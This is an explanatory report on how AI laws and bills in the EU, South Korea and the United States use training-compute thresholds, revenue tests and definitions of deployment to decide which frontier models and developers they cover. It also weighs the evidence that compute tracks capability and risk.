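# Defining Deployment and Compute Thresholds in AI Regulation

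## What these two definitions do in an AI law

Since 2023, governments in the United States and the European Union have written special rules for the most powerful general-purpose AI models, which can write text, produce images or program computers across many subjects. Under these rules, a developer may have to notify a regulator, test the model for dangerous abilities, guard it against theft or report accidents. Only a few companies build such models, so legislators need a way to specify which models the rules cover. They usually set a compute threshold, a fixed amount of training computation above which the rules apply. The first one in force, according to the law journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, was in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which has since been revoked. Legislators also have to specify when each duty begins. Many begin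 when the developer "deploys" the model or, in the EU's phrase, places it on the market.

The compute threshold sets how large a model must be for the law to cover it, and the definition of deployment sets when a model counts as released. A law with only the definition of deployment would put the same duties on a student who uploads a small translation program as on a company that releases a very large model. A law with only the threshold would cover the right companies but set no deadline for their safety tests, so a developer might be in breach over a half-trained model that nobody has used. Some duties need only the threshold, such as a duty to tell the regulator that a very large training run is under way, but a duty to publish a safety report before releasing a large model needs both definitions.

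A model's size is a proxy for its capabilities, which are what legislators worry about. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, describes limits on capability as preferable but limits computation instead, because nobody can confidently predict before training what a new model will be able to do. Computation is easier to predict. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, point out that companies plan and budget their large training runs carefully, so an estimate exists before the run starts, and the developer can calculate the actual figure before release.

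### Training compute and its unit

A model of this kind is a network of connected nodes. The strength of each connection is set by a number called a weight, and the model's content is a very long list of these weights. To find good values for them, a computer runs billions or trillions of training examples through the network, measures the errors and adjusts the weights to reduce them. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model, which is why so many of the proposed duties concern the security of the weights.

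Running a trained model is called inference, as when a user types a question and the computer passes it through the model's weights to produce an answer. One answer takes far less computation than a training run, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* observes that inference for hundreds of millions of users can add up to several orders of magnitude more computation than training. A training compute threshold does not count the computation used for inference.

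Training and inference both consist of simple arithmetic. One addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it. FLOP/s is the number of operations a chip can perform each second. The same article compares total compute to the distance a car has travelled and FLOP/s to its speed. In Heim and Koessler's example, Nvidia's A100, an AI chip, can perform 312 trillion operations a second, and if it ran at that rate for a week it would complete about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. A developer with a thousand chips and a year can therefore reach the same total as one with twelve thousand chips and a month. The distinction has legal consequences because Executive Order 14110 set one threshold for the operations used to train a model and another for the speed of a computing cluster,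 regardless of how the cluster was used.

The two most common figures in this field are 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. The second is ten times the first, which is easy to miss when both are written as exponents. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Clark converts them into chip time and cost. Nvidia's H100 performs about 2,000 trillion operations a second at low numerical precision, and Clark assumes that a developer gets 40% of that in practice. At that rate, a chip performs 2.88 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^25 FLOP takes about 3.5 million chip-hours and 10^26 about 35 million. With 10,000 chips, the smaller run would last two weeks and the larger one nearly five months.

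At $2 per chip-hour, Clark's price from early 2024, the chip time costs about $7 million and $70 million. He then added 50% for bugs and failed attempts, bringing the totals to roughly $10 million and $104 million. Heim and Koessler also got $7 million and $70 million before any such allowance, but they warn that their rental price is optimistic and that their estimates exclude staff and all computing beyond the main run. The cost of reaching a FLOP threshold falls as chips improve. On the older A100, Clark estimated that 10^26 FLOP would cost $119 million before allowing for bugs and failed attempts.

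### From the first training run to later updates

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides the making of an AI system into stages. It says that the stages overlap in practice and that different companies sometimes carry them out. A legal duty could attach at almost any stage. Early on, a regulator can still influence how the developer builds and protects the model but knows little about it beyond its size. By the time of release, the regulator has test results to read but can prevent much less.

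The first large training run, or pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and yields a "base model" with broad general knowledge. The natural duties at this stage are to notify the regulator and to protect the weights, which are worth stealing even before anyone outside the company has used the model. In the EU, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of it becoming known that it will, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission's guidelines, quoted by the trade news site PPC Land, date a model's lifecycle from the start of this run. That date matters because providers of the largest models must assess risks and maintain cybersecurity throughout the lifecycle, according to the law firm Freshfields.

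In post-training, the developer refines the base model, for example by training it further on selected material (fine-tuning) or by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones (reinforcement learning). This has usually taken much less computation than pre-training, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. A model that finished pre-training just under a threshold might cross it during post-training, if the law counts post-training computation. A duty to update the declared figure could also apply at this stage.

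Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specifications. A law could require tests for particular dangers at this stage and a record of the results. Some testers may work for other organisations, so people outside the company may have access to the model before it has any customers. A definition of deployment has to specify whether that access counts.

Next, or at the same time, the developer may use the model in its own business, for instance to write software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats this as internal deployment and notes that outsiders know especially little about systems used this way. A statute that defines deployment as making a model available to third parties would not cover internal use unless legislators added a separate duty, such as regular reporting on the risks. The Commission interprets "placing on the market"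 to include some internal use, namely use that is essential to a product or service for third parties or that affects the rights of people in the Union.

Limited access usually means that selected customers send requests to the model through an application programming interface (API), which connects their software to the developer's computers. The developer keeps the weights and can monitor requests and cut off access. Legislators could require the developer to publish a safety report at this stage or let it wait until anyone can sign up.

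General release can take the same form on a larger scale. It can also mean publishing the weights for anyone to download. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, and users can strip out its safeguards more easily. A duty to test such a model is of little value unless the testing must be done before publication.

Developers also keep changing models after release by fine-tuning them and connecting them to new tools and sources of information. If every update counted as a new model, the developer would have to produce a new set of documents each time. Under the Commission's guidelines, later development by the original provider remains part of the same model's lifecycle, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Commission* (2025). Heim and Koessler favour repeating the capability tests periodically and whenever an enhanced version amounts to a new model family.

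### Proxies and presumptions

Training compute is a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for something hard to measure. Speed limits are proxies too. California's basic speed law, in the 2007 text on Justia, forbids driving faster than is "reasonable or prudent" given the weather, visibility, traffic and road. Unreasonable speed is the real concern, but it is hard for a driver to judge and for a police officer to prove, so the state adds numerical limits, such as the 25 mph limit for residential districts listed in the City of Fullerton's *Vehicle Speeds*.

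Most of these numbers work as presumptions. A presumption is a conclusion the law draws from one fact until somebody proves otherwise, so it determines who has the burden of proof. Under Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 22351*, a speed above the limit is unlawful unless the driver establishes that it was safe in the conditions at the time, while a speed below the limit is lawful unless someone clearly proves that it broke the basic speed law.

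A driver who does 30 mph along an empty residential street on a clear, dry morning may break the speed limit while endangering nobody, and to that extent the rule is over-inclusive. It is also under-inclusive, because another driver can stay within the limit at 24 mph on the same street in fog so thick that he cannot see the kerb. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, treats both faults as normal features of rules. Under a minimum driving age of sixteen, for example, some fifteen-year-olds who would drive responsibly are excluded, while some forty-year-olds who drive irresponsibly are not. He also describes a stricter kind of speed limit, under which an officer may fine anyone who exceeds 55 mph and has no power to excuse a safe driver. If the officer is instead told to "ensure safe driving" and use her judgement, she can let the safe driver go, but motorists have much less idea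 beforehand of what she will allow.

Legislators can write a compute threshold into the definition of a covered model, so that a developer cannot avoid coverage by arguing that its model is harmless. They can also make the threshold a rebuttable presumption, as the EU did with its figure of 10^25 FLOP. A provider whose model exceeds that figure may argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument. The Commission may also designate a model below the figure as having systemic risk.

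Of these two corrections, excusing a case that a rule covers seems a smaller exercise of authority than extending the rule to a case it doesn't cover. Schauer illustrates this in a footnote with a restaurant's "No dogs allowed" rule, which could be relaxed to admit a well-behaved guide dog or stretched to keep out bears and pigs, though he cautions that the difference is open to dispute. Similarly, a regulator that excuses a harmless large model lifts a burden, while one that regulates a model below the threshold imposes duties on a developer who may have relied on that threshold. There is a good case for expressly granting the power to regulate below the threshold, as the EU has done.

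When a threshold covers harmless models or misses dangerous ones, the consequences depend on what the law requires above it. Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk and recommend it only as an initial filter. Crossing the threshold would trigger notification, testing and perhaps a few precautions, and the test results would determine which expensive safeguards the developer has to keep. Under that design, the developer of a harmless model above the threshold would face some paperwork and a round of tests. Missing a dangerous model is more serious, because it may never be tested.

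Deployment is also a proxy, though it looks more like a plain fact. The underlying concern is whether a model is in a position to affect people, and third-party access is a convenient sign that it is. But relying on access can overstate or understate the risk. An outside laboratory may have tightly restricted access for a week of tests, which poses little risk. A model that no customer has seen may already be running inside the company with access to important systems.

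### Why arms control is a useful comparison

Negotiators of nuclear arms treaties had to define when a weapon counted as deployed, under close scrutiny from an adversary with good reason to look for loopholes. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that "deployed" usually means ready to launch, so a warhead on a usable missile counts but one in a warehouse does not. Unlike missiles, model weights can be copied, but the drafting problem is much the same, and the treaties show how far a legal definition can depart from the ordinary meaning of a word. The 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union covered any intercontinental missile "contained, or [...] considered to be contained" in a deployed launcher, according to the US State Department's *START Treaty Definitions Annex*. After the United States retired its Peacekeeper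 missiles, their empty silos therefore still counted as deployed launchers, as the State Department's *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers* (2010) explains. Under the successor treaty, New START, a launcher counted as deployed only if it held a missile, so empty silos stopped counting without being altered.

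## The compute levels now written into laws and bills

Most general compute thresholds in current laws and bills are either 10^25 or 10^26 operations, but the consequences of exceeding them vary much more. In the EU, a provider above the threshold can argue that its model should be exempt from the strictest rules. California allows no such argument, but a developer's obligations there depend partly on its revenue.

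| Law or proposal | Compute level | Effect of exceeding it | Test of developer size | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 | Rebuttable presumption; notice to the Commission; risk and security duties | None | In force; duties began August 2025 |
| European Commission guidelines | 10^23, plus ability to generate language, images or video | Indication that a model is general-purpose; documentation and copyright duties | None | Non-binding guidance from July 2025 |
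| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the federal government | None | Revoked January 2025 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26, plus further conditions | Risk management duties | None for these duties | In force since January 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Transparency and incident reports; a safety framework from large developers | Over $500 million revenue in the previous calendar year | In force since January 2026 |
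| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | Safety framework and incident reports from large developers | Over $500 million annual revenue | Takes effect January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | 10^26 | Transparency and incident reports; audits and outside verification for larger developers | Two higher tiers, each with a revenue and a spending test | In committee; one sponsor is rewriting it |
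| Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework | 10^25 | Testing, disclosure and independent evaluation | Over $500 million AI revenue or $1 billion research spending a year | Company proposal; a related draft bill is circulating |

### The European Union and South Korea

Article 51 of the EU AI Act sets out when a general-purpose model has "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm in the EU that is specific to the most capable models. A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if it was trained using more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

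Article 52 lets the provider contest the presumption only by showing that the model, exceptionally and because of its particular characteristics, does not present systemic risks. The provider must submit its arguments with its notification.

When the Commission designates a model below the 10^25 threshold, it applies criteria from an annex to the Act, including the number of parameters, the size of the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. Another criterion is high impact on the market, which the Act presumes if at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to the model. A provider that stays just below the compute threshold may therefore still face the systemic-risk duties, particularly if its model becomes popular.

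The lower European figure, 10^23 FLOP, is used to judge whether a model is general-purpose. The Act defines such models by their generality and the range of tasks they can perform, which a small developer can't easily measure. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 therefore offer an indicative test, under which a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

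The 10^23 threshold is indicative, so unusual models can be exceptions in either direction. Under the guidelines, a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took ten times that amount, and a model below the threshold can qualify if it is general enough. The guidelines express the Commission's reading of the Act and do not bind the courts, whereas the 10^25 presumption is part of the Act itself.

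South Korea's AI Basic Act also uses a compute level, applying its risk management duties only to systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, a figure the government set by presidential decree. Under the decree, a system must also meet conditions about how advanced it is and how seriously it could affect people's lives, safety or rights. In the EU, by contrast, exceeding the compute figure is sufficient unless the provider persuades the Commission otherwise.

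### The American figure of 10^26

Executive Order 14110 introduced a threshold of 10^26 operations into American policy. Companies training models above that level had to tell the federal government about their training activities, their protection of the weights and the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousandth of the general figure. Developers also had to report computing clusters with a theoretical maximum speed above 10^20 operations a second. A cluster running at that speed would complete 10^26 operations in less than twelve days.

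President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Congress had not put the order's thresholds into a statute, so the federal reporting duties ended. State law kept the general threshold but not the separate ones for biological models and computing clusters.

California's SB 53, in the text on Counsel Stack, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Including integer operations, which are arithmetic on whole numbers, prevents a developer from avoiding the law by changing the number format used in training. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, have a general design and be adaptable to many tasks, so the law would not cover a very large model that could only forecast the weather.

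SB 53 gives the developer of a frontier model no hearing to show that the model is harmless, and it does not let officials designate a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations because it performs unusually well. The law is therefore more predictable than the EU's and cheaper to administer, but California would have to amend it to correct a bad result.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computation. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law, with a threshold of 10^26 operations and a $500 million revenue test.

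Illinois has since joined them with SB 315. The governor had not yet signed it when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the three state laws with a federal draft released in June 2026. By October, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counted Illinois among the states that had enacted frontier legislation.

Utah nearly adopted the same figures. Its HB 286 would have applied to developers training models with more than 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties for those earning at least $500 million a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill passed a House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote to the Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the Senate.

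### Proposals in Congress

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a longer June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that the draft set a revenue threshold even for the basic category of "frontier developer". The July bill dropped that threshold, so any organisation that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, whatever its revenue.

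The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the duties that come with that status. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model, and must report critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The compute threshold also limits this emergency power, so the Secretary could not use it against a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, even if that model turned out to be dangerous.

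The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) posted on Trahan's website prints the compute threshold as "10✖26", which would be only 260 operations if read as multiplication. The sponsors' summary and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) both give 10^26, the only reading that makes sense in the bill. The text also refers to "subsection (l)" for the threshold, although its definitions are numbered. This apparently means definition 12, "Frontier model", since l is the twelfth letter. Committees routinely correct drafting errors like these.

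The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill and might proceed without Obernolte. Trahan released an outline on 19 November, but no new bill text had followed by the end of the month. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January.

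Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recommends a lower threshold in its Advanced AI Framework (2026). The framework would cover developers whose models need more than 10^25 FLOP to train, if those developers also meet a revenue or spending test. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it called 10^26 "an acceptable starting point" but warned that the law might miss some powerful models.

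Anthropic has since circulated a draft bill among members of Congress. A spokesperson said that it represents the framework's proposals, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) repeats the framework's revenue and spending test but does not give a compute figure for the bill. The draft therefore probably uses the framework's compute figure of 10^25, but this is not confirmed.

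Two other congressional proposals attach different consequences to compute thresholds. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would send systems trained with more than 10^26 operations to an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Companion bills from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would trigger a pause at 10^25, the figure that triggers a presumption in Europe. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*, reports that the restrictions would last until a federal review process was operating, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison.

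The federal executive branch has meanwhile returned to frontier models, but without binding rules. Shortly before the June draft appeared, Trump signed an order establishing voluntary agency reviews of new models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Agencies still need some way to select models for review, but developers can decline without breaking the law, so the selection rule matters much less than a threshold that carries penalties.

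### Tests of developer size

Many of the American measures combine the compute threshold with a second test based on the developer's revenue or spending. Legislators use this second test to spare smaller organisations, such as a university consortium that trains one very large model. The test can determine either whether the law applies to a developer or whether the developer has additional duties.

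California uses revenue to add duties. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. It must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, in addition to publishing a transparency report for each released model. A developer that reaches only the compute threshold must publish a high-level transparency report, according to the *SB53 APCP Analysis* (2025), written for a state Assembly committee. Counting affiliates' revenue prevents a large company from avoiding the additional duties by moving its AI work to a subsidiary with no sales.

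The FRONTIER Act has two tiers above the basic one. Over the preceding 36 months, a large frontier developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, an average of only about $333 million a year. It has to publish a safety framework, register with the Under Secretary and pay for an annual independent audit. For a very large developer, the thresholds over the same period are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, and it must also retain a licensed organisation to assess whether its safeguards are adequate.

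Anthropic's framework imposes obligations only on developers that pass a size test, which requires annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research and development budget above $1 billion. The FRONTIER Act instead requires developers to meet both a revenue and a spending threshold.

These differences matter most for companies with unusual finances. Suppose a new laboratory raises several billion dollars, spends $2 billion a year and trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations before it has sold anything. Under California's law it would be a frontier developer but not a large one. The FRONTIER Act gives the same result, because spending without revenue does not satisfy its test. Anthropic's framework would apply to it in full.

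A car manufacturer with $100 billion in sales might spend $300 million over three years to train a general-purpose model using slightly more than 10^26 operations. California would treat the company as a large frontier developer because the state counts all its revenue, including revenue from cars. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would remain in the basic tier. It would fall outside Anthropic's framework unless it earned more than $500 million from AI.

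Anthropic's lower compute threshold therefore does not make its proposal stricter than SB 53 in every case. The proposal would cover a rich company's model at 3 × 10^25, which SB 53 leaves out, but not a poorer organisation's model at 2 × 10^26, which SB 53 covers.

The tests also differ in how quickly they cover a growing company. A company whose revenue rises from $200 million in 2026 to $3 billion in 2027 does not become a large developer in California until January 2028, and by then it may have released several models. The FRONTIER Act repeats its calculation on the first day of each month. After the act's first year, a developer that newly qualifies as large has 90 days to publish its framework and arrange an audit.

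### When a developer crosses the threshold

A training run might take three months to cross 10^26 operations. If the law applied only from that point, the developer could spend those months without any of the protections it requires. Legislators have therefore used different methods to make coverage start earlier.

SB 53 can apply to a developer before its training run passes the compute threshold, because the law counts computation the developer intends to use. It defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model and who has used, "or intends to use", enough computation to exceed the threshold. A company planning a run of 2 × 10^26 operations therefore becomes a frontier developer when it starts training, not when it buys the chips or writes the plan.

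The FRONTIER Act also includes a developer that has "initiated the training", but it omits the words about intention. The natural reading is still that a developer qualifies when it begins a run planned to exceed 10^26, since otherwise "initiated" would add very little. But a developer could argue that nobody has initiated the training of a frontier model until it is clear that the run will exceed that level. Restoring California's wording would remove this ambiguity.

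Both texts define the model in the past tense, as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. This leaves a gap in duties that refer to the model instead of the company. If thieves copy the weights two-thirds of the way through a training run, the developer is already legally a frontier developer, but the stolen weights may not yet belong to a "frontier model". The developer could then argue that it need not report the theft as a critical safety incident.

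A developer that abandons a training run raises a similar problem. If it planned to use 2 × 10^26 operations but stopped at 5 × 10^25, the resulting model is below the threshold, and the developer can release it without a frontier transparency report. Whether the company was a frontier developer before it stopped depends on how much compute it intended to use, which its budgets and training plans would have to show.

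The EU also requires providers to notify the Commission. Under Article 52, the two-week notification period can begin before the model reaches 10^25 FLOP, as soon as the provider knows that it will. According to the Act's recitals, this is because large training runs require advance planning and reserved computing capacity. In its guidelines, the Commission therefore expects providers to estimate total training compute before the main run begins. A provider that schedules a run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP and completes its estimate on 1 March should notify by mid-March, even if training will last until May.

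California does not require an equivalent notice for each run. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to register themselves, but not their individual models. The Under Secretary would know which companies were likely to be training frontier models, but not necessarily when a particular run had started. The European duty is more useful to regulators who want time to prepare before a new model exists.

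### Who may move the number

In the EU, Article 51 directs the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act when technical developments, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware, require it. A delegated act is secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within a set period. The Commission can use one to raise or lower the threshold. It needs only to issue new guidelines to revise the indicative 10^23 figure.

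The Under Secretary created by the FRONTIER Act could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. The Under Secretary would review them at least every two years and publish a decision on whether an increase was warranted. Any increase would go through the ordinary federal notice-and-comment process and take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

This restriction protects smaller developers from an official extending the law to them without a vote in Congress. But it fits badly with the bill's instruction that the Under Secretary set each threshold at the level that best covers models presenting catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. If better algorithms allowed developers to train a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, the threshold should be lowered under this instruction, but the Under Secretary would have no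 power to lower it. The bill also does not make clear whether the Under Secretary could reverse an earlier increase that proved to be a mistake.

The bill as introduced would give states little room to make up the difference, because it bars them from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's November outline would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). A state might then be able to apply similar duties from 10^25 upwards while the federal threshold stayed at 10^26.

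Under California's SB 53, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions of frontier model and frontier developer, but only the legislature can change them. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would similarly require a joint resolution of Congress before a new definition could take effect. Anthropic's framework proposes that a government agency review the criteria at least annually, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually be better than one based on training compute.

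When a threshold is set in dollars, the amount of computing it allows changes with prices, even if no one amends the law. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would apply to systems whose training cost more than $100 million in computing at US cloud prices, if the operator also earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. At the early 2024 price that Clark used, $2 per chip-hour, $100 million would have paid for about 1.4 × 10^26 operations on Nvidia's H100. If the price fell to $1, a developer could use twice as many operations to train a model without being covered by the act.

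## Whether training compute picks out the right models

The argument for a compute threshold is that models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. Before starting a training run, a developer knows roughly how much computation it will take, and outsiders have ways to check the figure. Legislators can therefore use training compute to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, without waiting for them to be finished.

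Heim and Koessler defend a modest version of this argument, recommending compute only as a first filter. They would let a law require some safeguards at the threshold as a precaution, provided that the developer can later drop any that prove unnecessary. They think most other AI rules should not depend on training compute. For example, a program that unfairly rejects job applicants is a problem however little compute was used to train it.

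### Compute and capability

Researchers have found that a model's errors fall in a regular way as its training compute rises, a pattern known as a scaling law. For a language model, the error, or "loss", measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. In the simplest form of the law, loss is proportional to C^−b, where C is training compute and b is a small constant. If b is 0.05, roughly the value in early work on language models, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations should therefore perform almost exactly like one trained with 1.1 × 10^26, but California's SB 53 covers only the larger one.

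Loss also differs from capability. Heim and Koessler say only that the two tend to improve together. Nobody can tell from a loss figure whether a model will be able to find flaws in banking software.

Heim and Koessler rely on scaling laws that describe pre-training, but they also cite estimates that post-training improvements can be worth as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute. Yet fine-tuning usually took only about 1% as much computation as pre-training when they wrote in 2024. If two developers each pre-trained a model with 2 × 10^25 operations, the one with better post-training could end up with a model that performs like one pre-trained with 10^26 or even 4 × 10^26 operations and given no post-training.

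In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker questioned whether training compute is a good proxy for risk and warned that a threshold could soon be obsolete. Part of her evidence was that small new models can outperform much larger old ones. Heim and Koessler accept that she raises relevant problems but reply that she describes the existing laws inaccurately and pays too little attention to the limited role thresholds play in them. Her comparisons are good evidence against leaving a threshold unchanged for a decade, but weaker evidence against using compute to separate models from the same year, which is all a first filter has to do if it is kept up to date.

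Small models overtake large ones because developers keep finding better algorithms and training data. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in early 2025 that the requirement was falling about fourfold a year, or halving every six months.

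The difference between these rates matters to legislators. If a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 operations, then two years later, at the central estimate, a developer could reproduce it with about 1.25 × 10^25. With a halving time of 14 months, it would take about 3 × 10^25, and with one of 5 months, less than 4 × 10^24, well below even the European threshold. Heim and Koessler point out that such progress is gradual and that a developer who adopts a better algorithm is not evading the law. Both points are fair, but the regulator still misses a model trained with less compute than the threshold.

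Developers can also improve results after training by giving the model more computation for each question. OpenAI's o1, for example, works through a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) finds that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, partly because of this "test-time" computation. It also mentions training on data produced by other models, and systems that learn by playing against themselves. Outside experts, including Heim, wrote the study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

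Existing thresholds do not count inference, the computation used to run a model after training. If one customer lets a model work on a problem for ten seconds and another lets the same model work for ten hours, the second may get a far better answer, but the model's training compute and legal status are the same. Executive Order 14110 came closest to covering inference with its separate threshold for computing clusters, which can run models as well as train them.

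Adding inference compute to the training total would be a poor way to fix the threshold. A chatbot that answers a billion easy questions uses a lot of computation without becoming more capable, and nobody knows before release how popular it will be. Safety depends on how much computation a user can apply to one difficult task. Testers can account for this by giving the model as much time and computation as a well-funded attacker could use.

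The evidence is thin. Erben and colleagues say they would probably have given different advice a year earlier. Of the companies that had recently released reasoning models, only the Chinese developer DeepSeek had published detailed information about its training methods or use of compute. For the others, the study relied largely on limited data and informal conversations with employees.

### Capability and danger

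Heim and Koessler give two reasons to expect more harm from more capable models. Many abilities can be used for good or bad purposes, so a model that can repair software flaws can probably exploit them too. People also use more capable models more widely and rely on them more, so a failure does more harm.

Heim and Koessler note that a model's danger also depends on the number, skill and willingness of malicious users, and on society's ability to withstand attacks. A model that can find flaws in hospital software is more dangerous before hospitals install the fixes than after, although its training compute has not changed.

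Small specialised models are a harder case for a compute threshold. A model trained on DNA sequences with 5 × 10^23 operations might help somebody design a pathogen but fall far below every general threshold. The revoked executive order's lower threshold for biological models would have covered it. SB 53 and the EU's systemic-risk rules would not, because they apply only to general-purpose models. Heim and Koessler answer that other regulations partly deal with such models. Relying on those regulations is reasonable as long as they exist, but a frontier AI law does not ensure that they do.

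Compute is also a poor guide to how many people a failure would affect. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations might have 200 million users, while one at 10^26 might have a few dozen researchers. Heim and Koessler therefore suggest combining compute with the number of users when the aim is to catch the most widely used models. Regulators can count users only after a model is released.

### A figure available before training

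Compute's practical advantages are easier to defend. The developer has an estimate of the total before training starts, and a cloud company that rents out the chips can potentially confirm the final figure without learning how the model works. Because computation costs money, a threshold also tends to leave out organisations with small budgets, at least when legislators first set it.

Heim and Koessler add that compute thresholds are hard to evade, because a developer that cuts its training compute will generally get a less capable and less risky model. That holds for large cuts, but a developer just above the threshold would give up little capability by going below it. A developer planning a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations could stop at 9 × 10^25 and avoid SB 53 altogether. Under the simple scaling law above, the model's loss would be only about 1.4% higher. Evasion would be much harder for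 a company that wants to compete with models at 10^27, since it would have to give up more than nine-tenths of its computation to stay below the threshold.

### Lowering the threshold or raising it

Better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold over time, because a fixed one would leave out increasingly capable models. But developers are also spending more on training. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year, so the number of models above any fixed threshold keeps rising. Some will come from organisations with less money, for which compliance is a heavier burden, and the regulator has to oversee them all. Heim and Koessler treat this as a reason to raise the threshold. Another reason would be experience showing that models just above it pose little risk.

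*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models different training compute thresholds would cover by the end of 2028. It considers fixed thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and a relative threshold that covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date.

| Threshold | Public models in April 2025 | Median forecast | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
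| 10^25 | About 30 | 165 in total by the end of 2028 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 81 in total by the end of 2028 | 45 to 148 |
| One-tenth of the largest run to date | Not given | 14 to 16 new models a year | 6 to 35 a year |

To get these numbers, Kumar and Manning first projected the total computation available for AI. They assumed it would grow by a factor of about 4.1 a year, a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3. They assigned 40% of the total in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028, to training publicly released models. They then divided the training share among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch AI's database of notable models. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest accounted for about 90% of the computation.

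The forecast is sensitive to the share of the world's training computation that goes to the largest run, for which Kumar and Manning used values between 5% and 50%. If the largest run uses half, at most two models can be that large, but if it uses 5%, there could be twenty.

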